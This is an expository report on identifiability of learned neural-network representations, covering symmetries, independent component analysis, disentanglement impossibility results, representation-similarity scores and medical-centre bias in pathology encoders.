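# Identifiable deep representations, and which learned features a prediction relies on

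## Learned features, downstream predictions and the problem of identifiability

The early layers of a deep neural network usually turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into a list of numbers, which the remaining layers turn into a prediction. Researchers call the list a representation and each number in it a learned feature, because nobody specifies in advance what the numbers should measure. In statistics, part of a model is identifiable if the evidence behind the model is enough to determine that part. A representation is therefore identifiable if all models that fit the evidence equally well have learned the same features, apart from simple differences such as the order of the features. If someone explains a prediction by pointing to a feature that has no counterpart in an equally good network, the explanation may describe an accident of training.

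### Encoder and head

An encoder h turns the input x into the representation z = h(x), a vector of features z₁, z₂ and so on. A head c turns z into the prediction, so the whole model is f(x) = c(h(x)). Where the encoder stops and the head begins is partly a matter of choice. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives the first ten layers of an image classifier as an example of an encoder; the later layers then make up the head. In other cases the head is a separate and much simpler model, fitted after the encoder has been trained. Upstream work is training the encoder, usually on a large general collection of data. Downstream work is building something on its features, such as a classifier or a risk score. Downstream users often cannot repeat the upstream training, so they use the features as they are.

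In digital pathology, a laboratory stains a thin slice of tissue and scans it, a pre-trained encoder converts each small patch of the scan into a vector, and a head predicts something of medical interest from the vector. De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) compared ten publicly available encoders of this kind in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, using 2,000 patches from five cancer types and five medical centres. They deliberately used simple heads, including logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the features and converts it into a probability. On features from the encoder Phikon-v2, one logistic regression head predicted the cancer type correctly for 83% of patches, and another predicted the medical centre correctly for 99.3%.

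According to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026), centres differ in staining procedure, scanner hardware, surgical technique and laboratory protocol. None of these differences is a property of the patient's disease. Errors in predicting cancer type were also linked to the centre. Another head classified each patch by a vote among the patches with the most similar features. When this head misclassified a patch using Phikon-v2 features, the closest patches of the wrong class came from the same centre as that patch in more than 95% of cases, compared with 20% expected by chance. Of the ten encoders, only Virchow2 grouped patches more by cancer type than by centre, and only slightly. In newer work, *A Distributional Robustness Margin For Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) reports that every patch encoder it evaluated still had samples for which the medical centre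 affected the features more than the biology did.

A hospital that buys such a system will want to know whether a given diagnosis relies on the appearance of the tissue or of the stain. To answer in terms of features, somebody has to say which features encode the tissue's appearance and which encode the stain's. That assumes the features can be divided this way.

### Generating factors and the mixing function

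A generating factor is an unobserved quantity that helped to produce the data, such as the kind of tissue, the strength of the stain or the settings of the scanner. The mixing function g maps the vector u of factors behind an image to the image itself: x = g(u). (Many papers write z for both the factors and the learned features, but this report uses separate letters.) The word "mixing" fits because a single pixel usually depends on several factors. A region may be dark purple because its cell nuclei are crowded or because the stain is strong. Only x is observed, so an encoder would have to undo an unknown function to recover the factors. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) uses the standard term for this difficulty, calling two accounts of the factors and the mixing observationally equivalent if they give the observed data the same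 distribution.

A toy case from *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem. Each image is black except for one white square. The horizontal position p of the square's centre and its half-width r determine the colour of every pixel, so p and r are the generating factors. An encoder trained on these images might output p and r, but it might just as well output p − r and p + r, the positions of the square's left and right edges. Both outputs carry the same information, because half the sum of the edge positions is p and half their difference is r. But "feature 1 matters for this prediction" would refer to the centre's position in the first encoder and the left edge's position in the second.

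For computer-drawn squares, the factors exist because a programmer chose them, although the programmer could have specified edges instead. For tissue scans, it seems reasonable to treat stain and scanner as factors because they are physical things. For text, the assumption that such factors exist is much harder to defend. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, point out that research on the insides of language models has no true concept labels to compare with. They suggest asking what a representation allows an investigator to find out and change, rather than whether it matches a true set of factors. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (2026) takes a stricter position, arguing that there is no point in treating concepts as basic explanatory variables if the process behind the data is not uniquely recoverable. The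 two positions imply different standards for a representation. Agreement among trained networks is also a separate goal from agreement with the world, since networks can learn the same representation without it matching the world.

### Identifiability in classical statistics

Statisticians met this problem long before anyone trained a deep network. A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, one for each value of a parameter θ. In the textbook definition by Casella and Berger, which Nelson and colleagues quote, θ is identifiable if distinct values always give distinct distributions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, write the same condition the other way round:

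p_θ′ = p_θ* implies θ′ = θ*.

The mean μ and standard deviation σ of a bell curve are identifiable by this definition if σ must be positive. Without that restriction, σ and −σ would give the same curve. The definition doesn't depend on sample size because it concerns what could be determined from unlimited data. Econometricians have a related but more demanding notion. In 1950, Koopmans and Reiersøl asked whether only one underlying structure within a model could have generated the observed distribution. Asking this requires assuming that the model contains the true structure.

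Identifiability fails most simply when two parameters appear only as a sum. *Collinearity of predictors in regressions*, a page in the manual for the statistics program Stan, describes observations that follow a normal distribution with mean a + b. Adding any constant q to a and subtracting it from b leaves the distribution of the data unchanged. The values (1, 2), (0, 3) and (−500, 503) for (a, b) therefore fit equally well, however many observations are collected.

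Stan's *Problematic Posteriors* reports a fit of this model, in which the sum of a and b is identifiable but the individual values are not. The middle 90% of the estimates for a ran from about −2,300 to 6,000, and those for b covered the mirror image of that range. The estimates for the sum stayed between about −0.01 and 0.33. Four separate runs of the fitting procedure agreed on the sum but gave different values for a and b.

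One common remedy is to add a prior, meaning an assumption about plausible values. With a prior that centres a and b on zero with a standard deviation of 10 each, the range for a shrank to between −12 and 12. This narrowing came from the prior, not the data. The standard deviation of a in that fit was 7.1, which is what the prior alone implies once the sum of a and b is known (10 divided by the square root of 2).

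### From weights to functions

For a neural network, the parameter θ is the full set of weights. Take a network with a single layer of d hidden neurons. Neuron j computes φ(w_j · x + k_j), where w_j holds its incoming weights, k_j is a constant and φ is a fixed activation function. The output adds up the neurons' values, each multiplied by an outgoing weight v_j:

f(x) = v₁ φ(w₁ · x + k₁) + … + v_d φ(w_d · x + k_d).

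Swapping neurons 1 and 2, along with all their weights, changes the list of parameters but not the function, because the sum has the same terms in a different order. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts d! equivalent orderings for a layer of d neurons. That is 3,628,800 for ten neurons and roughly 10¹⁵⁸ for a hundred.

Many networks also have a continuous freedom, like the trade between a and b. The common activation ReLU keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Doubling its input therefore doubles its output, so 2·ReLU(3x + 1) is the same function as ReLU(6x + 2). *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states the general rule that the function does not change when a neuron's incoming weights and constant are multiplied by any positive number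 and its outgoing weights are divided by that number. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025), a survey, lists further cases. In a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, one set of attention weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix without affecting the output, provided a second set is adjusted to cancel it.

The classical condition therefore fails for any ordinary network with two interchangeable hidden neurons, no matter how much data is collected. An engineer could require, for example, that neurons be ordered by their first weight, but this rule would be a convention, much like the prior on a and b.

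These symmetries sometimes account for all the ambiguity. Zhao and colleagues cite theorems from the early 1990s showing that, under certain conditions, two networks with the S-shaped activation tanh that compute the same function have the same weights, except for the order and sign of their neurons. ReLU networks can have further ambiguity. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(0·x + 0) and one that computes ReLU(0·x − 1) both output zero for every input, but no reordering or positive rescaling turns one into the other.

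Under the tanh theorems, a network's function fixes its hidden neurons and therefore what they compute, but this requires two networks of a known type that agree exactly. Separate training runs on finite data are unlikely to agree exactly, and somebody who knows only the predictions cannot assume a known type of network. *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) points out that if we append an extra quantity to the representation, such as the medical centre, and extend the head to ignore it, every prediction stays the same even though the representation has changed. Predictions are therefore evidence about the combination of c and h, but they do not determine what each contributes.

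Roeder and colleagues responded to the problem with the weights by working in function space instead of parameter space. They asked whether, with unlimited data, there is a single best representation function, regardless of which weights implement it. They wanted features that come out the same every time because such features are more reliable to build on and spare people wasteful retraining. Working in function space makes all the redundancy inside the encoder irrelevant. For example, swapping two neurons in a middle layer leaves h(x) the same for every x, so the output of any head stays the same too.

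Some redundancy remains at the layer that feeds into the head. Swapping two neurons there, along with the corresponding weights in the head, swaps features z₁ and z₂. This changes h but not the predictions, so researchers don't require h to be exactly unique and state their theorems "up to" some class of simple transformations.

### What "this prediction relies on feature 3" could mean

Suppose two hospitals train the same architecture on the same scans from different random starting weights, and their models are equally accurate. An analyst at the first hospital reports that a certain prediction relies on feature 3. If the second network has learned the same features in a different order, feature 3 might correspond to its feature 41. Both training runs then learned the feature the report describes, which is some reason to connect it with the data or the task. If the second network's features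 are instead blends of the first's, there may be no single feature that corresponds to feature 3, and the weight that a head puts on a feature will depend on the choice of coordinates. The report can still be true in that case, but only of the first network.

Such a sentence may be enough for an engineer who has to repair a deployed system and needs facts only about that system. It causes problems when a reader takes it as a finding about cancer or applies it to the next version of the model. Squires and Ravikumar describe a practical case, in which two runs of a feature-extraction method return different features, so the same edit to a supposed concept changes the underlying network in different ways. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state, with every claim of this kind, the exact quantity they mean, the kinds of manipulation of the network that the claim covers, and which alternatives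 their evidence cannot distinguish.

The pathology result is more secure here than a claim about feature 3 would be, because De Jong and colleagues made no claim about any single feature. They measured how well a head could recover the medical centre from the whole vector and which patches lay close together. They found a strong trace of the centre in all ten encoders, which differ in design and training. One unlucky run is therefore an unlikely explanation, although encoders with similar training data could share a flaw.

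The statement "this prediction relies on feature 3" may be about the data or the task, or only about one training run. Which it is depends partly on the mathematical conditions under which equally good models must share their features. It also depends on what "relies" means, which people who use the word often don't specify.

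## What "identifiable up to a simple transformation" means

Two encoders h and h′ agree up to a transformation T if h(x) = T(h′(x)) for every input x. A representation is identifiable up to a set of transformations H if the encoders of any two models that fit the evidence equally well agree up to some T in H. H therefore contains all the differences that the evidence leaves open, and a smaller H means that the models must have more in common.

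Researchers normally require H to be a group. This means that H includes the transformation that changes nothing and the inverse of each of its members, and that applying two members in a row gives another member. Reorderings of features, for example, form a group. If H contained only rotations by at most 10 degrees, it would not be a group, because two of them can add up to 20 degrees. Encoder A could then match B, and B could match C, without A matching C.

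### From loose to tight

Suppose one encoder for the images of white squares outputs (p, r), where p is the horizontal position of the square's centre and r is its half-width. The table shows what an equally good encoder might output under different choices of H. In the example for block-diagonal maps, the square can also move vertically, so the first encoder outputs (p, q, r), where q is the vertical position.

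| Set H | Possible output of the second encoder | What the two encoders share |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | (p + r², r) | The information they contain |
| Invertible linear maps | (2p + r, p + r) | Everything a weighted sum of features can express |
| Rigid maps | ((p − r)/√2, (p + r)/√2) | Distances between images |
| Block-diagonal maps | (p + q, p − 2q, 3r) | The division into groups of features |
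| Permutation with a separate invertible function per feature | (log r, p³) | A one-to-one match between features |
| Permutation with scaling | (−2r, 3p) | A one-to-one match, with each pair of features proportional |

Identifiability up to any invertible map guarantees very little. Both encoders contain the same information, but a head may need to be much more complicated to extract it from one than from the other. Linear identifiability rules this out for simple heads. If a weighted sum of one encoder's features predicts something, so does a weighted sum of the other's, although the weights differ. In the table's example, a head that simply outputs p has to subtract the second encoder's second feature from its first. (Many theorems also allow an added constant, which makes the map affine.)

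Rigid maps are rotations, reflections and shifts. In the table's example, the encoder outputs the square's left and right edges divided by √2, which amounts to a 45-degree rotation. Rigid maps preserve distances, so a head that predicts by a vote among the nearest examples gives the same answer with either encoder. A general linear map can change which examples are nearest.

Block-diagonal maps mix features only within fixed groups. With only two features, a single block allows every invertible linear map and two blocks allow only rescaling, so block-diagonal maps add nothing new. With more features, they can be useful. If all well-fitting pathology encoders kept the tissue features in one block and the stain features in another, a hospital could ask whether a diagnosis relies on tissue or stain, even if no single feature were the same in every encoder.

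The table runs only roughly from loose to tight, because some of the sets overlap without one containing the other. Cubing a feature is not linear, and a 45-degree rotation mixes features. Permutations with scaling are exactly the transformations that are both linear and feature by feature. If the features must also have variance one, the only scaling left is a choice of sign, and H is the set of signed permutations. Nelson and colleagues argue that nothing can generally settle the remaining choices, since there is no good reason to measure an object's position from left to right rather than from right to left.

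### The intersection recipe

Xi and Bloem-Reddy (2022), in *Indeterminacy in Generative Models*, found a general way to work out H for models that describe how generating factors produce data. Such a model permits certain distributions of the factors and certain mixing functions. Suppose that two accounts of the data are equally good, one with mixing function g and the other with g′. We can take a value of the factors in the first account, apply g to get an image, and then undo g′ to get the factors of that image in the second account. The whole trip is the transformation

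T = g′⁻¹ ∘ g.

T has to meet two conditions. It must be possible to build it in this way from two permitted mixing functions, and it must turn one permitted factor distribution into another. Xi and Bloem-Reddy proved that these conditions are also sufficient, so

H = (transformations allowed by the mixing functions) ∩ (transformations allowed by the factor distributions).

Their theorem assumes that different factor values never produce the same noise-free data and that all permitted mixing functions have the same range of outputs. Squires and Ravikumar extended it to a wider class of models with random mixing, including mixtures in which a hidden category determines which bell curve each observation comes from.

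A modeller can therefore make H smaller by restricting the mixing, the factors or both. Data from several known environments also help if the mixing function is the same in all of them, because a single T must then work for every environment's factor distribution. If only the identity remains in H, Xi and Bloem-Reddy call the model strongly identifiable. Many tasks don't need strong identifiability. For example, applying an invertible function to a feature doesn't change whether it is independent of some observed variable.

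### Linear mixing, worked through

Independent component analysis (ICA) is a method for recovering independent factors from their mixtures. In its linear form, the data are x = Gu, where u is the vector of factors and G is an unknown matrix. For example, several microphones in a room each record a different weighted sum of the speakers' voices.

The mixing functions here are linear and invertible on their range, so T can be any invertible matrix. If we also assume that the factors are independent and have variance one, their covariance matrix is the identity matrix I. The transformed factors have covariance matrix TTᵀ, which must also equal I because they have to meet the same assumption. T must therefore be an orthogonal matrix, which is a rotation or reflection.

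If the factors are Gaussian, the recipe can recover them only up to a rotation. The density of independent Gaussian factors with variance one depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the factors doesn't change their distribution, and no amount of data can determine which rotation is correct.

Non-Gaussian factors behave differently. Rotating two factors by an angle θ gives

z₁ = cos θ · u₁ − sin θ · u₂,
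z₂ = sin θ · u₁ + cos θ · u₂.

Unless θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, both factors appear in both sums. Darmois proved that if two weighted sums of independent variables are independent, every variable in both sums must be Gaussian. So if at most one factor is Gaussian, z₁ and z₂ can be independent only when θ is a multiple of 90 degrees. Such a rotation only swaps the factors or flips their signs.

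For example, let u₁ and u₂ be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. After a rotation by 45 degrees, the four possible points are (√2, 0), (−√2, 0), (0, √2) and (0, −√2). The new features are dependent, because whenever one is non-zero the other must be zero. They still have variance one and zero correlation, so checking correlations alone would not reveal the dependence.

Comon proved the general result for linear ICA in 1994. Squires and Ravikumar derive a version of it from their recipe and state that the factors are identified up to relabelling. That claim is slightly too strong, because flipping a factor's sign also preserves its variance and keeps it independent and non-Gaussian. The correct H is the set of signed permutations.

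Requiring variance one is a choice of units, and without it H also includes rescaling. Xi and Bloem-Reddy use this to explain an apparent inconsistency between textbooks. Factor analysis, an older method, has the same linear form as ICA but fixes the factors' distribution as a standard Gaussian. Rescaling would change that distribution, so users of factor analysis worry about rotations but not scale. ICA doesn't fix the distribution, so scale remains undetermined.

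ICA often starts by whitening the data, which means applying a linear map that makes the features uncorrelated and gives each one a variance of one. It then searches for the rotation that makes the features least Gaussian. Nelson and colleagues apply the same two steps to the features of trained networks.

### Agreement between runs and agreement with the world

The recipe compares two accounts of the data with each other. Nelson and colleagues call agreement between such accounts statistical identifiability and separate it from structural identifiability, which is agreement with the factors that really produced the data. Both definitions concern models that achieve the lowest possible expected loss, as if training had worked perfectly on unlimited data.

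A model is statistically identifiable up to a set of transformations H if any two optimal encoders h and h′ satisfy h = T ∘ h′ for some T in H. It is structurally identifiable up to H if every optimal encoder h satisfies T ∘ h = u for some T in H, where u(x) denotes the true factors behind x.

Real networks are unlikely to satisfy either equation exactly, so Nelson and colleagues also define near-identifiability, which allows an error of at most ε:

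‖h(x) − T(h′(x))‖ ≤ ε (statistical),
‖T(h(x)) − u(x)‖ ≤ ε (structural).

The bound has to hold for all inputs except a set with probability zero, so a small group of unusual images on which two encoders disagree is enough to make ε large. The size of ε also depends on the units of the features, so an error of 0.1 matters much less when feature values span hundreds than when they span 0.2.

Structural identifiability implies statistical identifiability because two encoders that each match the world up to a transformation in H also match each other up to a transformation in H. If T(h(x)) = u(x) and T′(h′(x)) = u(x), then h(x) = T⁻¹(T′(h′(x))), and the combined transformation is in H because H is a group. With errors of up to δ, Nelson and colleagues bound the disagreement between the encoders by 2Cδ, where C limits how much the transformations can stretch distances. For rigid maps, C is 1.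 General linear maps can stretch distances by any amount, so the bound may be useless for them.

The reverse does not hold, because a model can be consistently wrong. Nelson and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line fitted to a curved relationship. If the true relationship is y = x² and x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight line is y = x − 1/6, and everyone who fits a line to enough data will find it. That line predicts −1/6 at x = 0, although y is never negative.

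The same thing can happen with learned features. Principal component analysis (PCA) takes as its first feature the direction in which the data vary most, and as its second the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent factors with variance one, and let the data be x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₁ + u₂. With unlimited data, PCA's first feature is proportional to 1.62u₁ + u₂ and its second to 0.62u₁ − u₂. Every run gives the same features apart from their signs, but each feature mixes the two factors. If at most one factor is Gaussian, linear ICA would recover u₁ and u₂ from the same data.

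This example also shows why a claim of identifiability has to specify H. PCA recovers the factors here up to an invertible linear map, but not up to permutation and scaling, the level of recovery needed to make a statement about a single factor.

Linear ICA may have encouraged people to treat the two notions as one. Nelson and colleagues point out that Comon's theorem is about statistical identifiability but applies only when the data are a linear mixture of independent factors. Otherwise, a decomposition into independent components may not exist.

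Structural identifiability also requires deciding what counts as the true factors. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus and colleagues, 2026) describes an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Resistance depends on temperature, and voltage equals current times resistance, so only two of the four can vary freely. An encoder that outputs temperature and current captures the whole state of the circuit, but one that also outputs voltage has still learned a real quantity. Which quantities should count as the true factors depends on the task and cannot be determined from the representation alone.

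### Disentanglement, similarity and interpretability

Disentanglement usually means that each learned feature tracks one generating factor, though *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) notes that no definition is widely accepted. Disentanglement is a property of a single representation, whereas identifiability concerns all the optimal ones. One training run can produce a disentangled representation by chance, even if other equally good runs do not. A model that is identifiable up to a linear map may still mix every factor into every feature. But if a model is structurally identifiable up to a permutation of the features and a separate function applied to each, every optimal encoder is disentangled.

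Representational similarity is an observation about particular trained networks, such as a high correlation between their features. Identifiability can help explain it. Reizinger, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use identifiability theory to account for the idea that networks trained by different methods converge on the same representation. This explanation is incomplete because the theorems for many common models assume that two networks assign exactly equal probabilities to the data, and *Challenges in Explaining Representational Similarity Through Identifiability* points out that practical models rarely do. Similarity can also have other causes, such as starting two training runs from the same weights.

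Identifiability is also separate from human interpretability. PCA returns 1.62u₁ + u₂ every time, but that combination may not correspond to anything people have a word for. A feature that people can easily name may also appear in only one training run.

### Measuring agreement

Researchers use several scores to measure how closely two representations agree. They compare two trained encoders to assess statistical identifiability, and usually compare an encoder with the known factors of artificial data to assess structural identifiability.

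The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how well the individual features of two representations match. It uses the absolute correlation between each feature of one representation and each feature of the other, pairs the features one-to-one to give the highest total correlation, and averages over the pairs. With ordinary (Pearson) correlations, a perfect score means the representations agree up to permutation, scaling, and added constants. Spearman correlations compare ranks instead of values, so they also allow a separate increasing or decreasing function for each feature.

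The R² of a linear fit is the share of the variance in one representation that a linear function of the other explains. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) treats the two representations symmetrically. It finds a weighted sum of the features in each representation, chosen so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and the score is the average of the correlations. Both scores are suited to linear identifiability, but neither distinguishes a reordering of the features from a thorough mixing of them.

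CCA gives a noisy, low-variance direction as much weight as a high-variance one. SVCCA tries to avoid this by first discarding the directions with the least variance, but these may contain a weak, important feature. Rescaling a feature can also change which directions SVCCA keeps, so its score can change under linear maps that don't change the CCA score.

The DCI scores, which Eastwood and Williams introduced in 2018, need known factors. A probe, meaning a small extra model, predicts each factor from the features and records how important each feature was. Disentanglement (D) is high if each feature matters for only one factor, completeness (C) is high if each factor needs only one feature, and informativeness (I) is high if the predictions are accurate. For a single feature, the disentanglement score is

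Dᵢ = 1 − H(Pᵢ),

where Pᵢ is the feature's importance divided among the K factors and H is here the entropy with logarithms to base K. With two factors, a feature used only for one of them scores 1, a 90–10 split scores 0.53 and an even split scores 0. The overall D is an average weighted by importance.

Eastwood and colleagues worked out when these scores imply identifiability. Suppose there are as many features as factors, all with variance one, and D, C and I all equal 1. With a linear probe, the features then match the factors up to a signed permutation. With a nonlinear probe, they match the factors up to a permutation and a separate invertible function for each feature. The nonlinear result requires an invertible, differentiable probe and an importance measure that is zero only if the probe ignores the feature. Some common importance measures don't meet the second requirement, because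 a feature that sometimes helps and sometimes hurts can have an average importance of zero.

The next table applies the scores to three encoders, calculated for two independent factors that are spread evenly between −1 and 1.

| Encoder output | MCC (Pearson) | MCC (Spearman) | R² | CCA | D (linear probe) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−2u₂, 3u₁) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| (u₁, u₂) rotated by 45° | 0.71 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
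| (u₁³, u₂³) | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

R² and CCA are higher for the rotated encoder than for the cubed one, although every rotated feature mixes both factors equally. MCC and D are higher for the cubed encoder. A Pearson MCC of 0.71 is the lowest value that any rotation of two independent factors with equal variance can produce, though it may look like decent agreement.

Correlated factors can inflate MCC further. Suppose an encoder outputs (2u₁ + u₂, u₁ + 2u₂) and the factors have equal variance. Its Pearson MCC is 0.89 if the factors are independent and 0.99 if their correlation is 0.9, even though the encoder mixes them in the same way. In experiments by Joshi and colleagues, MCC reached 0.97 for encoders that mixed correlated factors. Correlation can have the opposite effect on D, lowering the score of a good encoder.

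MCC is also unreliable with many features and few samples, because some features will match by chance. Joshi and colleagues found that for an encoder that outputs pure noise, MCC grows roughly as √(2 log m / n), where m is the number of features and n is the number of samples. For 10,000 features and 100 samples, this is about 0.43. CCA can fail even more badly, finding perfect correlations between unrelated representations once each has at least as many features as there are samples.

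D can also fail to detect missing factors. In one of Joshi and colleagues' tests, it stayed perfect even though the encoder had lost nine of ten factors, because each remaining feature still matched only one factor. Informativeness would reveal the loss if the factors were independent. In the circuit example, however, leaving out resistance and voltage loses no information, and none of the scores can distinguish this harmless omission from a harmful one.

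Joshi and colleagues built their encoders by formula instead of training them, so the failures come from the scores and not from poor training. But their tests don't show how often these failures occur with trained networks. R² was the most reliable score in these tests, failing only on missing factors, but it cannot support a claim about an individual feature. To make such a claim, researchers need a feature-level score such as MCC, along with the correlations among the factors and the score that random features would get with the same number of samples.

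## Why neither the data nor the predictions fix the representation

Linear ICA recovers independent factors if at most one of them is Gaussian. That guarantee disappears if the mixing function can be any invertible function, which is the more realistic assumption for photographs or tissue scans. In 1999, Hyvärinen and Pajunen showed that an enormous number of solutions then satisfy independence. In *Publications*, an annotated list of his papers, Hyvärinen calls the solution "highly non-unique" if the data have no temporal structure. Labels don't remove the problem, because very different representations can produce exactly the same predictions.

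### Independent features from any data

One of the constructions in the 1999 paper goes back to Darmois, who published it in 1952. It turns any two observed variables x₁ and x₂ with a joint density into two independent features:

1. Rank x₁ among all observations: z₁ = P(X₁ ≤ x₁). A value of 0.7 means that 70% of observations have a first variable no larger than this one.
2. Rank x₂ only among observations with the same x₁: z₂ = P(X₂ ≤ x₂ | X₁ = x₁).

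Within every group of observations that share a value of x₁, z₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Knowing x₁ therefore gives no information about z₂, so the two features are independent. They also keep all the information in the data, since undoing the two rankings in turn recovers the original observations.

For example, let u₁ be the wait for a first bus and u₂ the further wait for a second. Suppose the waits are independent and follow an exponential distribution with a mean of one. We observe only the arrival times, x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = u₁ + u₂. Ranking x₁ first gives

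z₁ = 1 − exp(−u₁), z₂ = 1 − exp(−u₂),

so each feature matches one factor. But nothing in the construction says which variable to rank first. If the second bus arrives at time x₂, the first is equally likely to have come at any moment before that, so starting with x₂ gives

z₁ = 1 − (1 + x₂) exp(−x₂), z₂ = x₁/x₂ = u₁/(u₁ + u₂).

These features are also independent and evenly spread, but each depends on both waits. Waits of 1 and 3 give features of about 0.91 and 0.25. If the second wait falls to 1, the features become 0.59 and 0.50, so changing one wait changes both features. Linear ICA would recover the original waits here, because the mixing is linear and the waits aren't Gaussian. The second pair of features becomes an alternative only when nonlinear encoders are allowed.

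Besides changing the order of the variables, one can begin with a function that combines x₁ and x₂ and still find a second feature independent of it, as Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023) point out in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judged by independence alone, any observed variable could be one of the underlying factors. Knowing the distribution of the factors wouldn't help, because applying a separate function to each feature can give it any distribution.

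With more variables, the construction ranks each variable's value among observations that have the same values for all the earlier variables. Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) note in *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* that the resulting features are independent even if the true factors were dependent. Independent features are therefore no evidence that independent factors produced the data.

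### Rotations that leave the data unchanged

The other construction starts from the factors instead of the data. Suppose an invertible map m mixes the factors but leaves their distribution unchanged. Then

x = g(u) = (g ∘ m⁻¹)(m(u)),

so the factors m(u) with the mixing function g ∘ m⁻¹ account for the data exactly as well as u with g. In the intersection recipe of Xi and Bloem-Reddy, the mixing functions no longer rule anything out, and H contains every such map.

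For two independent Gaussian factors with variance one, any rotation is such a map. The angle can even depend on the distance r = √(u₁² + u₂²) from the origin:

z₁ = cos θ(r) · u₁ − sin θ(r) · u₂,
z₂ = sin θ(r) · u₁ + cos θ(r) · u₂.

Rotating each point about the origin by an angle θ(r) that depends only on its distance r from the origin doesn't change the distribution, because each point stays on its own circle and the density is constant around each circle. If θ(r) = 90° × r, for example, feature 1 equals −u₂ at distance 1, −u₁ at distance 2, and an even blend of both factors at distance 0.5. "This prediction relies on feature 1" would then refer to different factors for different inputs, and no linear map could correct this.

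The problem can also arise with non-Gaussian factors. *Causal Component Analysis* (2023) constructs a distribution-preserving map for factors whose density is flat in the middle. The map can rotate the points inside a disc where the joint density is flat and leave all others in place. The rotation angle shrinks to zero at the disc's edge, so the map stays continuous. Two encoders related by such a map would disagree only on inputs whose factors lie inside the disc.

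Gresele and colleagues also describe a detour that works for independent factors with smooth densities:

1. Convert each factor to its rank between 0 and 1.
2. Convert each rank to the Gaussian value with that rank.
3. Rotate the Gaussian values.
4. Convert the results back to ranks, and then to the original distributions.

If the factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a 45-degree rotation in the third step sends (0.8, 0.5) to about (0.72, 0.72). The full sequence of steps preserves the factors' distribution, whereas rotating the factors directly would change it.

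Restricting the mixing function can exclude these alternatives, though some strong restrictions fail. *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis* (Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf, 2022) proves that an angle-preserving mixing of three or more factors is identifiable up to order, signs, shifts and a common scale, if at most one factor is Gaussian and the densities are reasonably regular. Requiring the mixing to preserve volume is not enough, which is plausible because the rotation with a varying angle preserves area.

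All these constructions also treat the observations as separate draws from one distribution. Many later theorems use further constraints from time order or an auxiliary variable.

### The impossibility theorem and 12,000 networks

By 2018, many researchers were trying to learn disentangled features from unlabelled images. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved that, for two or more independent factors with a density, infinitely many invertible maps preserve the distribution while making every output depend on every input almost everywhere. The proof converts the factors to Gaussian values, mixes them with a rotation or reflection whose matrix has no zero entries, and converts the results back.

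Suppose a method has found features that each track one factor. The same data can also be described by a second set of factors that thoroughly mix the first, and the features are entangled relative to that second set. A method that uses only the images learns the same features under either description, so it cannot be right about both. Locatello and colleagues argued that success requires assumptions built into the method that also suit the data, and that researchers should state those assumptions. They did not conclude that the task is hopeless in practice.

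Locatello and colleagues then tested six methods based on the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses each input into a few noisy features and reconstructs the input from them. Training also pushes the features towards a chosen distribution, usually independent Gaussians, which brings back the ordinary rotation problem. Each method adds or strengthens a penalty intended to encourage disentanglement. They trained every method at six penalty strengths, with 50 random seeds, on seven image data sets, for a total of 12,600 networks with the same architecture and ten features each.

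On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. With a lucky seed, a poor setting often beat a good one whose seed was unlucky. Locatello and colleagues found no way to recognise the good runs without labels, since measures such as reconstruction error had no consistent relationship with disentanglement. Settings chosen on one data set did at least as well as a random choice in 59.3% of trials on another data set, and in 54.9% if the disentanglement score also changed.

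The experiment tested the methods of 2018, mostly on simple artificial images. It also doesn't directly demonstrate the theorem, which concerns models that fit the data equally well, because some of these runs may have trained badly. Still, runs that had learned the same features up to order and scale should have received similar scores, so the large effect of the seed is evidence that many runs didn't learn the same features.

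### Different representations with the same predictions

Labels provide evidence about the whole prediction f(x) = c(h(x)). Sevetlidis defines a fiber as the set of all permitted pairs (h, c) that produce the same f. By Sevetlidis's criterion, the predictions determine a property of h if and only if that property is the same for all pairs within each fiber.

If the property has the same value for every pair in a fiber, we can find that value from f by choosing any pair that produces f. But if two pairs in a fiber give different values, f is compatible with both, so even knowing f completely doesn't determine the value. Knowing only the accuracy tells us even less, because different prediction functions can be equally accurate.

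To show that a property fails the criterion, append an unused quantity q(x), such as the medical centre:

h′(x) = (h(x), q(x)), c′(a, b) = c(a).

Then c′(h′(x)) = c(h(x)) for every x, so we cannot conclude from the predictions that a representation contains no information about the centre. By the same argument, we cannot conclude that it is compressed or unaffected by mirroring the image.

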